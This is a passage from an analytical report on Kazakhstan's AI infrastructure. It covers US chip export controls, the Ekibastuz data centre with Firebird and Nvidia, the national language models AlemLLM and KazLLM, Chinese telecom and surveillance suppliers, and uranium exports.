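6. The operator keeps to the conditions for as long as it has the chips. American officials can ask to inspect the site, and the operator has to know who its customers are.

The last stage became much more important in November 2026. Until then, American controls dealt mainly with where a chip was and who owned it, so a Chinese company could rent computing time abroad on chips it could not buy. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimated that such remote access could account for a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026, according to Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. A BIS rule in force since 19 November is meant to close this gap. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will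 give a company from an embargoed country access to computing power above a set threshold. The threshold equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

The rule also covers chips that are already installed. If a Kazakh data centre began renting that much capacity to a Chinese company, its owner or operator would need American permission first, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. Using an intermediary would not avoid this requirement because, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule also covers a third-country customer that trains models for a restricted company. Suppliers must also obtain information about how a data centre checks its customers. If the operator will not provide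 it, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping.

A Chinese company could not avoid the rules by building its own data centre in Kazakhstan. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed in May that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, wherever its subsidiary operates.

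### Whether Pax Silica changes the rules

Joining Pax Silica has not changed Kazakhstan's legal position. The country groups predate the initiative and have no category for its signatories. In October 2023 BIS extended the chip controls from China and a few other countries to 43 destinations, including all of Group D:1, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*. In January 2025 the Biden administration replaced this with the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally abolished it. The licence requirement again covers the D groups, so Kazakhstan is roughly where it was in 2023.

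The treatment of other countries also suggests that signing the Declaration does not determine a country's export licence terms. Singapore was one of the first governments to sign, yet the November rule added it to a list of five countries to which advanced chips now need a licence because of the risk that they will end up in China. BIS reviews those applications case by case, without the presumption of approval that Kazakhstan has. Singapore's one advantage is an exemption for recipients with American headquarters. The United Arab Emirates, another signatory, received better terms in July 2026, but through a separate rule written for it. Uzbekistan has signed the WAICO agreement but not the Declaration, and it is in Group D:1 with Kazakhstan under the same presumption of approval.

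Membership could still matter where officials have discretion, for example in how quickly they process an application or what conditions they attach. Kazakhstan's largest licence became public in August 2026, less than two months after Madiyev signed in Washington, so a political benefit is possible. But the same company had already obtained a licence for Armenia in 2025, before Pax Silica existed. Armenia is also in Group D:1 and has not signed the Declaration. A commercially credible project backed by an American company seems enough to explain each licence.

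### The first national supercomputer

Kazakhstan's government had planned to finish the country's first supercomputer in 2024 with Presight, an Emirati company. The Diplomat's *Kazakhstan's Bid for AI Sovereignty* (2025) reported that US export restrictions had held up the Nvidia chips. Kazakhstan had long relied on Russian computing systems, but Russia was also short of AI chips. One expert suggested that Astana could turn to Huawei instead.

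At the time, Kazakh developers saw the delay as a serious handicap. The Astana Times quoted Madina Abdrakhmanova, a data scientist at Nazarbayev University, who said her country needed permission while Elon Musk was free to buy 100,000 graphics cards. The ministry was still negotiating with Washington. Vladimir Kuryatov, a Kazakh commentator, argued that the request had no hidden purpose and that the use of the chips would be as transparent as possible.

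The supercomputer seems to have arrived without the licence. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan's New Supercomputer Marks Breakthrough in National Tech Independence*, Madiyev said the United States had introduced a quota in January 2025 that let Kazakhstan import the chips without a special licence. The government then hurried to design the system, upgrade a data centre and take delivery before May, when stricter rules were due.

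Madiyev most likely meant the exception for small orders in the AI Diffusion Rule, which many governments resented for restricting their access to chips. BIS measures chips by total processing performance, a score for computing power, and Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) puts the exception's limit at 26.9 million points per recipient per year. The November 2026 threshold of 12 million points equals about 750 H200s, so the earlier limit allowed roughly 1,680. The Kazakh machine, Alem.Cloud, is well below this. It has 64 HPE servers, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan entered the TOP 100 supercomputers in the world*, and such servers usually hold eight GPUs each, which would make 512. Kazakhstan therefore probably obtained its first supercomputer under this exception.

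The equipment arrived in May 2025, and Tokayev launched the supercomputer on 9 July. It can perform up to two billion billion calculations a second (two exaflops) at the low numerical precision common in AI work. It later ranked 86th in the TOP500, a world list of supercomputers that uses a higher-precision test. Startups, universities and government agencies can use it for free, and established technology companies get a discount.

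Kazakhtelecom, Kazakhstan's largest telecommunications operator, brought in a second H200 machine for its data centre in Almaty, as Orda.kz's *NVIDIA H200 Supercomputer Arrives in Kazakhstan, Launch Expected in 10 Days* reported. By October 2026 the company had 400 H200s and 480 newer B300s in Astana and Almaty, according to Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *NVIDIA отметила роль «Казахтелекома» в развитии ИИ-инфраструктуры Казахстана*.

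BIS abolished the small-order exception along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, so if Kazakhstan ordered the same machine today, the exporter would need a licence. The presumption of approval makes a refusal unlikely, but the Kazakh government would again have to wait for an American decision.

### Data Center Valley

In 2025 Madiyev cited expert estimates that the country would eventually need at least 10 exaflops of computing power, which is five times the capacity of Alem.Cloud and equivalent to about 2,600 H200s. The government's main project, Data Center Valley at Ekibastuz, is supposed to hold 100,000 GPUs of more powerful types, which only makes sense if most of the capacity is for foreign customers. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Olzhas Bektenov Reviews Progress of Data Center Valley Project in Pavlodar Region* presents it as a site for international cloud companies and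 the start of a new export industry.

The AI ministry sponsors the project, and Kazakhtelecom will operate it. Their main partner is Firebird, an American company that builds AI data centres. Firebird's Kazakh subsidiary is to obtain and finance the computing equipment, while Kazakhtelecom provides power, cooling and telecommunications, according to Caspian Post's *Kazakhstan, Firebird Ink $10 Billion AI Deal With Nvidia Support*. Nvidia helps with the design and supplies the chips.

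Firebird is young for a project of this size. Pravda.Ru's *Kazakhstan Proceeds With Ekibastuz Data Center Complex Despite U.S. Regulatory Concerns* (2026) reports that it was founded in 2025 and that Gaziz Donenbay, a Kazakhtelecom manager, was questioned about its short history. He replied that the company had passed the necessary checks, had contracts to sell capacity to large cloud operators, and had opened a data centre at Razdan, in Armenia, in August 2026. The Razdan centre is evidence that Firebird can obtain and run licensed chips. But it opened with 6,100 GPUs, about a sixteenth of the number planned for Kazakhstan, and somewhat later than its original target of the second quarter of 2026. Firebird also has strong backers. Korzhumbayev, in *NVIDIA Founder Says Kazakhstan Is Emerging as Part of Global AI Infrastructure*, reports that the American cloud company CoreWeave has invested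 in it and that Nvidia intends to.

#### The $10 billion package

The parties signed their first agreements after a government meeting on 16 June 2026. The Next Web's *Kazakhstan signs a $10bn AI deal with Nvidia-backed Firebird* points out that the agreements could total $10 billion, and that Nvidia is a supplier, not a financier. The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Secures $10 Billion AI Investment With NVIDIA, Firebird* (2026) described them more loosely as agreements worth $10 billion with Firebird and Nvidia. The main documents are a framework on strategic cooperation between the ministry and Firebird, and a binding term sheet between Kazakhtelecom and Firebird. A term sheet sets a deal's main terms before the full contract. The firmest part is a $5 billion first phase, which still depends on financing, power and chips arriving on schedule. On 2 October Kazakhtelecom, a company called KT-Telecom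 and Firebird's subsidiary signed a further initial agreement to build a data centre.

Ten billion dollars for 100,000 GPUs comes to $100,000 each, which has to cover the rest of the server, networks, cooling and buildings as well as the chip. The first phase has a similar cost, about $111,000 per GPU, if its $5 billion pays for the 45,000 GPUs that Firebird has a licence to bring in.

Madiyev expects the project to earn at least $3 billion a year in exports, nearly three times the country's IT exports in 2025. Each of the 100,000 GPUs would have to earn $30,000 a year, or about $3.40 an hour if customers rent every GPU around the clock. Few data centres are ever full, so the target is optimistic. Much of the money would also pay for the imported chips, which Firebird finances. Kazakhtelecom would keep what it earns from power, cooling and connections, but no published figure shows the size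 of that share.

#### Whether 186 megawatts is enough

Madiyev plans to commission 186 megawatts of capacity in 2027, or 1.86 kilowatts for each of 100,000 GPUs. Server makers rate a rack of Nvidia's GB300 system, which holds 72 GPUs, at about 132 to 140 kilowatts, or 1.83 to 1.94 kilowatts per GPU. So 186 megawatts would just about run the racks at full load, leaving little or nothing for cooling, storage and networking between racks, which typically add a fifth or more to the load.

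Firebird's plans allow considerably more power for each GPU. In August Korzhumbayev described Firebird's Ekibastuz campus as a 125-megawatt project. If that campus is for the 45,000 licensed GPUs, each has about 2.8 kilowatts. In Armenia, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region's Largest AI Factory in Armenia*, the company plans more than 70,000 GPUs on 300 megawatts, or up to 4.3 kilowatts each. At these ratios, 186 megawatts would run between 43,000 and 67,000 GPUs.

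The first stage could therefore run roughly the number of GPUs Firebird has a licence for, but not the planned 100,000. Qazinform's *Week in Brief* (2026), from early November, gives a later figure of 304 megawatts for the combined capacity of three data centres in the first phase. That is more realistic for 100,000 GPUs, as it would be enough for between 71,000 and 109,000 on the same ratios.

Other published figures differ from these, mostly because they describe different parts or stages of the project. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda reported in October that customers had reserved all 215 megawatts of the first phase, and that the first data centre, of 50 megawatts, would start in the second quarter of 2027. ServerNews' *Казахстан расширит мощности ИИ ЦОД на чипах NVIDIA* adds that Firebird wants to reach about 500 megawatts in a second phase. The government is aiming for 1 gigawatt in all by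 2029.

#### The $115 billion estimate

Qazinform puts total investment in the project at $115 billion, which is hard to reconcile with other figures. At the price of the June package, $10 billion for about 300 megawatts, a gigawatt would cost about $33 billion. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told investors in 2025 that a gigawatt of AI data centres costs $50 billion to $60 billion, about half the Kazakh estimate. That estimate may include several generations of chips, power stations or later expansion, or it may be a mistake. It is more than a third of Kazakhstan's annual economic output, and nobody has announced where the money would come from. Yet the same report puts expected exports at $3.1 billion a year, almost exactly what Madiyev forecast in June for a $10 billion project. At that rate, it would take 37 years to recover $115 billion, even if running the site cost nothing.

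#### What exists so far

The table separates what Kazakhstan has from what it has been promised, as of early December 2026.

| Stage | What has reached it |
|---|---|
| Running | Alem.Cloud, with about 500 H200s; Kazakhtelecom's 400 H200s and 480 B300s |
| Licensed | 45,000 Grace Blackwell GPUs for Firebird |
| Under construction | The Ekibastuz site, with 50 megawatts due in the second quarter of 2027 and 186 megawatts by the end of that year |
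| Signed | The June framework and term sheet; the October agreement to build a data centre |
| Planned | 100,000 GPUs, 304 megawatts in the first phase, 1 gigawatt by 2029 and investment of $115 billion |

About 1,400 GPUs are thus known to be running on these systems, compared with 100,000 planned. The licence is the most important step since June because it was the one thing Kazakhstan could not arrange itself. It permits the export but provides no money for the chips and does not oblige Nvidia to deliver them. Pravda.Ru reported in late November that a contract with Nvidia was still expected, but the outlet is a weak source and gave the value of the June package as 10 billion tenge instead of $10 billion. Firebird's part is due to begin commercial operation in the third quarter of 2027.

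It is also unclear how much of the capacity Kazakh users would get, and the conditions on the Kazakh licence do not appear to be public. In Armenia, Firebird planned to reserve 20 per cent for domestic companies and sell 80 per cent to American firms operating in the region, according to OC Media's *US approves Nvidia chip exports for AI supercomputer project in Armenia*. A similar split in Kazakhstan would reserve 9,000 of the 45,000 GPUs for domestic companies, more than six times what these systems have now. Firebird has also promised a laboratory, Firebird Labs Kazakhstan, that would give local startups and researchers access to computing power.

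American politics became a further risk on 20 November, when President Trump threatened US technology companies with "a tremendous tax" if they build AI data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *Trump says he plans to penalise US tech companies* noted that he gave no details and had not yet told his officials. Madiyev replied four days later that the project would go ahead. He argued that Kazakhstan was doing the construction itself and only buying technology from American partners, and that Trump's words had not become law. Both points are correct, but the first is less reassuring than it sounds because Firebird, which is based in San Francisco, is supposed to finance the most expensive part of the project. A tax on American companies could easily be written to cover it.

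### Freedom Holding, Google and OpenAI

The other large plan for Nvidia chips comes from Freedom Holding, a Kazakh financial group that wants to build a $2 billion AI hub. ForkLog reported a memorandum with Nvidia for that amount. At the Ekibastuz price of $100,000 per GPU, $2 billion would buy about 20,000 GPUs. The AI ministry, Freedom Holding and the American bank Citi have since signed a memorandum that apparently concerns the same hub. According to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Plans to Establish a World-Class Artificial Intelligence Cluster*, the computing centre would serve government, researchers and businesses, and Citi would explore ways to finance it, which suggests the money was not in place when they signed. There is no report of an export licence or construction, so this hub is at a much earlier stage than Data Center Valley.

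Google Cloud has agreed to run a node in Astana, which would let Kazakh customers use Google's services from machines inside the country. This should make the services faster and help customers that have to keep their data in the country, but Google would still control the system. OpenAI is involved on a smaller scale, through licences that give Kazakh teachers access to its models without requiring any hardware in Kazakhstan.

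### Kazakh-language models on American foundations

Kazakhstan has more control over its two best-known language models, KazLLM and Sherkala, although both are based on Llama 3.1, an American open-weight model that Meta published in 2024. Their developers trained Llama further on Kazakh and other languages. This saves most of the cost of training a large model from scratch, which matters for a language with relatively little text online.

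The Institute of Smart Systems and Artificial Intelligence (ISSAI) at Nazarbayev University released KazLLM on 10 December 2024. It designed the model for Kazakh, Russian and English, with some support for Turkish (ISSAI, 2024). One version has 8 billion parameters and runs on a workstation, and another has 70 billion and is meant for data centres. ISSAI built on Llama because it was then among the strongest open models, and notes that Singapore's national programme, which had about $52 million, used the same family. Sherkala, a flagship Kazakh model with 8 billion parameters, was developed by Inception, an Abu Dhabi company, from an American base model.

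Neither model performs nearly as well as the leading commercial systems of late 2026. They are useful because they handle Kazakh well and because a ministry or bank can run them on its own machines, without sending data abroad. The developers could also repeat the work on a newer open model, including one from China.

### How the United States can cut off access

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used its export control powers against Anthropic's two most advanced AI models at the time, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It forced the American company to disable them for "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside", The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reported. According to Anthropic, the department worried that someone might compromise the models and that the wrong people would get them. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on 1 July, according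 to an October 2026 Lawfare analysis, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*.

Kazakhstan reached both of its main agreements with American partners that summer during those nineteen days. The Firebird documents date from four days after the order, and Madiyev signed the Pax Silica Declaration while the models were still unavailable. Partners got no exemption, since the words "any foreign national" covered Japanese and British users as much as Kazakh ones. A State Department representative told The National that promoting American technology and protecting it were compatible, and that Pax Silica was "built exactly on that understanding". The episode is good evidence that signing the Declaration does not secure Kazakhstan's access to American models.

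Kazakhstan's exposure depends on where the technology runs. Anthropic could switch its models off for foreigners because customers reach them over the internet, on computers that the company controls. OpenAI's licences for teachers have the same weakness, and Google's node in Astana would largely share it, despite being in Kazakhstan. KazLLM and Sherkala are the safest, because nobody can recall parameters that users have already downloaded. The AI Diffusion Rule's control on model parameters covered only closed models, and BIS has now abolished it.

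Chips are an intermediate case. The United States has no practical way to take back the H200s in Astana, which would keep working if relations worsened. But it could refuse licences for replacements and expansion, and press Nvidia to stop providing software updates and repairs. AI chips become commercially outdated quickly, so a country that lost access to new ones would fall behind within a few years. The effect would come sooner at Ekibastuz, because Firebird's licence covers only 45,000 of the 100,000 planned GPUs. Unless BIS has approved more without announcing it, the other 55,000 still need American approval.

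## Chinese models, networks and investment

American companies supply Kazakhstan's AI chips, but Chinese companies supply much of the related infrastructure, including mobile networks, data storage and street cameras. Since 2025 a Chinese company has also helped build the country's largest language model. Most of these arrangements are commercial contracts that predate WAICO, and there is no sign that any depends on Kazakhstan's membership.

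### Huawei and the telecom networks

Huawei is the most important Chinese supplier. Its business with Kazakhtelecom dates back to at least 2009, according to *Russia and China in Central Asia's Technology Stack* (Welch, 2025), a study for the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank. That year Kazakhtelecom signed an agreement with Huawei and the Bank of China for loans to buy Huawei equipment. Huawei later helped Kazakhtelecom build 4G networks and connect rural areas. The main mobile operators, Beeline, Kcell and Tele2-Altel, all use Chinese equipment.

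Bekturganov reports in *Kazakhstan–China Cooperation in the Field of Digitalization* that Beeline modernised more than 300 base stations with Huawei antenna technology, and that its average speeds in Almaty rose by more than 40 per cent between February 2024 and May 2025. Contracts to maintain and upgrade Huawei equipment at Kazakhtelecom, Kcell and Tele2 came to about 5.7 billion tenge (roughly $12 million) in 2024. The national railway, Kazakhstan Temir Zholy, signed an agreement with Huawei in May 2023, and by June 2024 it had finished the first stage of a new data network, which its head office in Astana can monitor. Huawei's manager in Kazakhstan said that the railway would use the company's Pangu language model, but it is unclear whether the railway does.

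Huawei's overall share of the network equipment market is uncertain. *Reordering Central Asia*, from the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, estimates it at 70 to 80 per cent. Welch traces the same figure to two anonymous former employees of Huawei and its Chinese rival ZTE, interviewed by the researcher Oyuna Baldakova. Neither Baldakova nor Welch could find a public source to confirm it.

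Operators' disclosures suggest a lower share in their fibre networks. At Transtelecom, a partly state-owned operator, Huawei equipment covers 11,000 of the network's 25,000 kilometres but provides only 400 of its 1,150 gigabits per second of capacity, about 35 per cent. Kazakhtelecom's main network uses equipment from both Huawei and Infinera, an American subsidiary of Nokia. The estimate could still be right for mobile base stations, although Beeline also uses Nokia base stations and Kcell signed a seven-year 5G agreement with Sweden's Ericsson in 2023.

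Operators also limit where they put Huawei equipment. Welch's and Baldakova's interviewees said government institutions prefer the American suppliers Cisco and Juniper for the core of their networks and use Huawei mainly at the edges. According to Baldakova, the operators' chief technology officers usually make these decisions, without any official state policy. Welch doubts this is enough protection, because equipment at the edge can still collect data in bulk and 5G blurs the line between edge and core.

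Kazakhstan is also using a Chinese contractor to reduce its dependence on Russia, which carries nearly all of its fast international connections. Kazakhtelecom and an Azerbaijani operator are building a 380-kilometre cable under the Caspian Sea. In May 2025 HMN Technologies, formerly Huawei Marine Networks, emerged as the contractor, at an estimated cost of $45 million to $60 million. Work had begun by August 2025, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute expected the cable to open by late 2026. In a memorandum reported in Qazinform's *Kazakhstan, international partners to develop digital Silk Road for AI infrastructure*, private foreign investors agreed with Madiyev to develop data centres and expand the cable, but left the amounts and terms to later agreements.

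### Cameras, data centres and satellites

Chinese suppliers have their clearest lead in surveillance cameras. The town of Aqkol started Kazakhstan's first "safe city" programme in 2019, with cameras from Dahua and Hikvision. Sergek, the leading Kazakh surveillance company, also uses Dahua cameras, and police in 14 cities use its system. The country has about 1.36 million cameras of all makes, of which 310,000 feed police command centres. Bekturganov estimates that Chinese companies may have more than half of the market. Sometimes a company other than the camera maker runs the system. By February 2025 Astana's authorities had handed management of their system, which includes Sergek equipment, to the Emirati company Presight.

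The Chinese share of data centre equipment varies by type. According to market research that Welch cites, Huawei had 60 per cent of the data storage market in 2022. In servers, the American companies Dell and HPE together had 65 per cent and China's Lenovo had 15 per cent. These figures predate the national supercomputers, which added American equipment.

In July 2025 China Mobile signed a memorandum with the Kazakh company Akashi Data Center for a large data centre in Astana. It is unclear whether anything has followed. Earlier projects are even harder to trace. In 2019 Kazakh media reported that an unnamed Chinese company was building one data centre and that the Chinese state electronics group CETC was building another near Astana. Two Kazakh digital rights experts told Welch that the government sometimes announces memoranda with Chinese companies but does not publish the contracts.

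Power equipment is the least documented area. In June 2025 Huawei signed memoranda with Kazakhstan's energy ministry and its sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna. Bekturganov describes them as covering software, AI and cybersecurity for the energy industry, so they are not evidence that Huawei supplies power systems for data centres. China is the world's largest producer of transformers and batteries, and some Chinese equipment may well be used at Ekibastuz, but the partners in Data Center Valley do not appear to have named suppliers for its electrical and cooling systems.

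China has yet to enter Kazakhstan's satellite internet market. Shanghai Spacecom is due to do so in 2027, as is the American service Amazon Leo, according to Qazinform's *Kazakhstan seeks higher oil output capacity estimate*. Starlink already serves about 1,500 railway carriages, and the national airline has fitted one aircraft with equipment from OneWeb, a European-owned operator. Kazakhtelecom is preparing to launch the Amazon service and expects it to reach more than 120,000 households.

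Kazakhstan probably has another reason to welcome the newcomers besides diversifying its suppliers. It wants satellite operators to route their traffic through ground stations inside the country. The journalist Bruce Pannier, whom Welch quotes, argued in February 2025 that this would give the authorities a "kill switch", and that both Amazon and Spacecom seemed willing to accept it.

### AlemLLM and 01.AI

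Kazakhstan presented its largest national language model, AlemLLM, in July 2025. El.kz's *Kazakhstan unveils Kazakh-language AI model* (2025) reported that the model's developers created it during a visit by Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China who founded the Beijing company 01.AI in 2023.

AlemLLM has 247 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for the larger version of KazLLM. Its mixture-of-experts design divides the model into many parts and activates only a few for each piece of text. Only 22 billion parameters are active at a time, so the model needs less computation than it would if it used all of them.

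#### What it was built from

The developers have not clearly stated which model they started from. Astana Hub's technical description says it customised the model with "technical support from 01.AI" but does not name a base model. El.kz and The Astana Times' *AlemLLM Kazakh Language Model Now Publicly Available* both mention a platform called "YuAI Lightning", probably a garbled reference to Yi-Lightning, which 01.AI released in 2024.

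*01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan* (Colville, 2026) also credits DeepSeek, another Chinese company. But AlemLLM cannot simply be DeepSeek's V3 or R1 with extra training in Kazakh, because those models are a different size, with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek's models could have contributed in another way, for example by generating training text.

If AlemLLM was built on 01.AI's Yi-Lightning, Astana Hub's test results suggest that most of its ability in Kazakh came from that base. On six Kazakh-language tests, AlemLLM averaged 82.6 per cent, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 77.6 and KazLLM at 76.6, while Yi-Lightning scored 81.2. Adapting the base model would therefore have raised the average by only 1.4 points, and AlemLLM did slightly worse than Yi-Lightning on two of the six tests. The comparison is dated because far stronger models have since appeared.

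#### Who hosts and uses it

AlemLLM runs on the state supercomputer without an internet connection, so that government data stays in the country. NITEC, a state IT company, developed the national AI platform through which agencies can use such models. Astana Hub published the model at a precision that takes up about 494 gigabytes, so it fits on one server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. Outsiders can download it under a permissive licence. By February 2026, 135 companies from 13 countries had done so, Kazakhstanskaya Pravda reported.

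The same article gave a total of more than 480,000 requests, including over 60,000 from the state sector. If these all went to AlemLLM, it handled roughly 2,400 requests a day in its first months, very few for a national model in a country of about 20 million people. Samruk-Kazyna had three assistants based on AlemLLM, one of which it calls a digital member of its board. Developers were working on 42 more products, including a legal adviser and a guide to public procurement. Tokayev said that month that public trust in KazLLM was still too low, according to Qazinform's *KazLLM与AlemLLM*. Officials declined to say how much the state had spent on either model.

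#### A joint venture with the government

Kazakhstan's relationship with 01.AI has since become much closer. The company signed an agreement with Kazakhtelecom in October 2025 to explore using AI in business and public services. In February 2026 Madiyev announced a joint venture that would operate the national AI platform, as the Kazakh technology site Profit.kz reported in *Китайская компания 01.AI будет развивать ИИ для госструктур Казахстана*.

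The venture, Q.AI, began work that summer under Dmitry Mun. He had left his post as vice-minister for AI on 22 June, three days before Madiyev signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Q.AI is to develop language models and AI agents for government and business. Reports of its launch do not mention the partners' ownership shares or any role in operating the national platform.

Its first large project is in rural schools. A pilot began on 1 September 2026 in ten schools, where teachers in Astana give live online lessons and AI analyses pupils' answers. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda's *ИИ внедрят в 2,6 тыс. сельских школ Казахстана к 2028 году* describes an agreement between Q.AI and 01.AI to extend the pilot to about 2,600 schools by July 2028. The platform runs on NITEC's systems and the state supercomputer. The pilot reached just over 50 pupils, so it is too early to judge the results.

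Lee also sits on Tokayev's AI council, so he advises the president while his company works for the government. Kazakhstanskaya Pravda reported that he and Ya-Qin Zhang, who founded Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research, spoke at the council's meeting in October 2026. Chinese specialists therefore have direct access to Kazakhstan's leadership, though executives from the Emirates also spoke at the meeting.

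### How a downloaded model differs from a network

A telecom operator depends on its equipment supplier for as long as the network runs. The operator needs spare parts, software updates and often the supplier's engineers, who may have access to the system while they work on it. Replacing the supplier is expensive because new equipment has to work with what the operator already has. One industry representative told Baldakova that operators cannot profitably change equipment once a network is at least half built. A supplier could therefore do serious damage by withdrawing, whether by choice or on its government's orders.

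A downloaded model such as AlemLLM or KazLLM keeps working whatever its supplier does. 01.AI cannot raise the price of NITEC's offline copy or read what officials type into it. Kazakh engineers can modify the model or replace it with another, including an American one. If they replaced it, they would have to retest their applications but not replace cables or base stations.

Some dependence remains, because a model reflects the choices of whoever trained it. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* describes a study of DeepSeek's R1 that found political censorship even when researchers ran the downloaded model themselves. It also cites work by the security company CrowdStrike in which R1 wrote insecure code about 19 per cent of the time. Politically sensitive details in the request, such as a mention of Tibet, made severe flaws up to 50 per cent more likely.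 AlemLLM probably has a different base model and may not behave the same way, but these findings are a good reason to test it before officials rely on it for legal advice or teaching.

Kazakhstan will also need a new base model when AlemLLM becomes outdated. According to Profit.kz's *Казахстан и глобальный стартап 01.AI создали СП*, 01.AI has shifted from training large general models to building custom systems for companies and governments. AlemLLM's successor may therefore have to start from another company's model. Q.AI adds a dependence on its staff. If they build and maintain the systems that ministries use every day, replacing 01.AI will become harder, even though the government keeps the model's files.

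### Training and finance

Chinese training programmes are likely to reinforce this reliance on people who know Chinese systems. Huawei has at least 20 academies for IT students in Kazakhstan, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. China also funds Luban Workshops, which teach technical skills on Chinese equipment. Kazakhstan's first opened in Ust-Kamenogorsk in 2023 and specialises in electric and hybrid vehicles. Eurasian National University in Astana planned a second for autumn 2025, focused on digital technology and AI. Graduates can work with other suppliers' products, but an operator that already has Huawei equipment will find it easier to hire people who can maintain it.

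Chinese direct investment in Kazakhstan reportedly reached $2.8 billion in 2025, which is substantial relative to the total Chinese investment stock of $11.4 billion reported by the Foreign Policy Research Institute. The institute also counts 224 Chinese projects under way in the country, with a total value of $66.4 billion, which is not the amount already spent.

No public breakdown shows how much of the $2.8 billion went to AI, but the share was probably small. Chinese investment has long gone mainly into natural resources, and now also goes into industry. Chinese companies control about a quarter of Kazakhstan's oil production, and in 2024 the two governments agreed to build a $1.5 billion copper smelter. The largest AI commitment the institute mentions is $143 million from Zhejiang University of Technology for a laboratory at Kazakhstan's Academy of Sciences. Even if the university had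 spent all of it in 2025, that would have been about 5 per cent of the year's total, and such research funding may not count as direct investment.

Investment figures are a poor guide to China's digital presence because they leave out equipment sales and loans. When Kazakhtelecom buys Huawei equipment, the purchase counts as an import, and any financing from a Chinese bank counts as a loan. Freedom Holding's owner, Timur Turlov, said in September 2024 that the group's telecom company would buy Huawei and ZTE equipment in yuan and was seeking Chinese finance. The group also plans an AI hub with Nvidia chips, so it is evidently willing to use both Chinese and American technology.

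### Does Chinese technology dominate?

ANKASAM's *Artificial Intelligence and Digital Multi-Vector Policy in Central Asia*, by an undergraduate student of international relations, argues that China still dominates the region's digital infrastructure despite the region's diplomatic balancing. It argues that AI is harder to divide among partners than defence or energy because chips, cloud services, models and standards often come together, which gives the main supplier influence over the rest. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC State Centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* likewise describes Chinese-built networks and data centres as a ready-made base for Chinese AI.

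The table compares the main suppliers in each part of Kazakhstan's infrastructure.

| Layer | Chinese suppliers | Other suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom networks | Huawei and ZTE; Huawei probably has the largest share | Ericsson, Nokia, Cisco, Juniper |
| International cables | HMN Technologies, laying the Caspian cable | Russian operators, which carry most traffic |
| Surveillance cameras | Dahua and Hikvision, perhaps over half the market | Presight, which manages Astana's system |
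| Data storage, 2022 | Huawei, 60 per cent | Dell EMC, 18 per cent; NetApp, about 7 per cent |
| Servers, 2022 | Lenovo, 15 per cent | Dell, 45 per cent; HPE, 20 per cent |
| Advanced AI chips | None known in the national systems | Nvidia |
| National language models | AlemLLM, with 01.AI | KazLLM and Sherkala, based on Meta's Llama |
| Satellite internet | Shanghai Spacecom, due in 2027 | Starlink and OneWeb; Amazon Leo, due in 2027 |

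The claim of dominance is fair for cameras and storage, and probably for mobile networks, but wrong for computing. Nvidia supplies all the advanced GPUs known to be running in the main systems, and will supply those that Firebird has a licence to import. Welch's list of leading cloud providers in 2023 includes Kazakh, Western and Russian companies but no Chinese ones, although Huawei has been trying to expand there.

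AlemLLM was made with a Chinese company and runs on American chips in a Kazakh state facility, which is also evidence that the layers need not come from one country. Kazakh developers have used American computing despite the country's Chinese-built telecom networks. In January 2026 the Kazakh startup Cybernet AI presented a speech recognition model for Turkic languages, which it had trained on GPUs provided by Microsoft, according to The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Develops Central Asia's Largest AI Model for Turkic Speech Recognition* (2026).

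But the American lead is narrower than it appears from the chip figures. Far more people use a mobile network every day than a supercomputer, and base stations stay in service for many years. The market shares are also three or four years old, from a time when Chinese companies were growing quickly. Huawei's storage sales, for example, tripled in 2022.

Kazakhstan therefore balances foreign powers in its technology as well as its diplomacy, largely by using different countries for different layers of the system. This prevents any one power from controlling the whole system but gives little protection within a layer. Nvidia could not keep the mobile networks running if Huawei stopped supporting them, and Huawei's storage could not replace AI chips that Washington refused to license. Kazakhstan is best protected where it already has working alternatives, as it does with language models and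 satellite internet.

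## The minerals, energy and transport routes Kazakhstan offers

Kazakhstan imports its AI chips and most of its network equipment. In return, it can offer mainly raw materials, some processing and a route to Europe. Uranium is by far the most important of these today. A plant in the east of the country also makes smaller amounts of specialised metals for electronics. A tungsten mine and a gallium facility, which both closely fit the aims of Pax Silica, have yet to produce anything.

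### Uranium

Kazakhstan mined about 40 per cent of the world's uranium in 2025, according to The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026). Kazatomprom, the national uranium company, reported 25,839 tonnes from all its operations and forecast 27,500 to 29,000 tonnes for 2026 in results published by Ticker (2026).

The United States is a large buyer of Kazakh uranium, which made up 28 per cent of deliveries to American reactor operators in 2025, according to the US Energy Information Administration (EIA). Canada supplied 32 per cent, Australia 15 per cent and American mines 7 per cent. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* put total deliveries at 18,040 tonnes, so Kazakhstan supplied about 5,000 tonnes, or a fifth of what it mines in a year.

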